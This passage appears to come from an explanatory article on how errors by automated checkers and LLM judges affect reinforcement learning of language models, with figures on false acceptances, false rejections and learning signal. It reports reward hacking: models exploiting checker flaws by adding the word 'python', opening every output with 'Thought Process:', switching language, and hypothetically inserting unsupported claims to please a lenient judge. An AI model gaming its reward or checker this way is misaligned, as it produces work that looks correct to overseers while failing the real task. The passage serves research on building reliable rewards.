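The average gain was 2.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second. Much of this came from HardVerify-Math, a set of questions whose answers are hard for a program to check. Without it, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. But the program graded the other three tests, so it may have rejected some correct answers there too. Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the program had rejected correct answers, so training on ordinary problems would probably produce a smaller gain.

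Other studies in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 papers, found similarly modest gains. One checker far more accurate than the standard program improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Models can also learn to avoid false rejections by changing how they write. In one experiment, a model began answering in Chinese after its checker rejected correct answers in English. Similarly, a model whose checker rejects "He said he was too tired to come" might learn to write "He declined" every time, which would be correct but would lose a natural way of answering.

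### The cost of a looser standard

Strict scoring usefully discourages models from inventing things. In the study by Pham and colleagues, a plain reward for each supported sentence reduced the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B's own sentences from 17.9% to 10.7%, although the model also copied more. A looser standard would weaken that deterrent.

Even in arithmetic, a checker that tolerates harmless differences can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a checker that permits a small relative error, presumably to allow for rounding. It rejects an answer that is off by one when the correct answer is below 10,000, but always accepts one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

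To compare the two kinds of error, consider the average reward for correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers earn 1 minus the false rejection rate, and incorrect ones earn the false acceptance rate. The difference is the signal the model can learn from:

signal = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

In one study in the survey, a rule-based program wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct mathematics answers and accepted no wrong ones. Its signal, which is 1 minus the two error rates, was 0.90. An LLM checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a signal of 0.50. The signal also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so GPT-4-Turbo's balanced accuracy of 57.7% on FaithBench corresponds to a signal of 0.15.

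False acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections, even when the signal is the same. In a programming experiment with a signal of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With a perfect checker, it scored 20.8. This is the most direct measurement of the trade-off, but the errors were random and the task did not involve implied meaning.

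Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging than random ones. When researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, a model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But when a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. In another experiment, an LLM judge tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

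Models could exploit a lenient support standard in the same way. If a judge accepts a claim of family relationship whenever someone says "honey", a model could learn to add such claims to every summary. No study in the survey tests this. Most of the studies involve mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that train a model use a Qwen model.

A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward. In one medical experiment with a weak judge, 39% of the newly credited criteria were credited wrongly at first, and this rose to 65% as training went on. The survey recommends measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.
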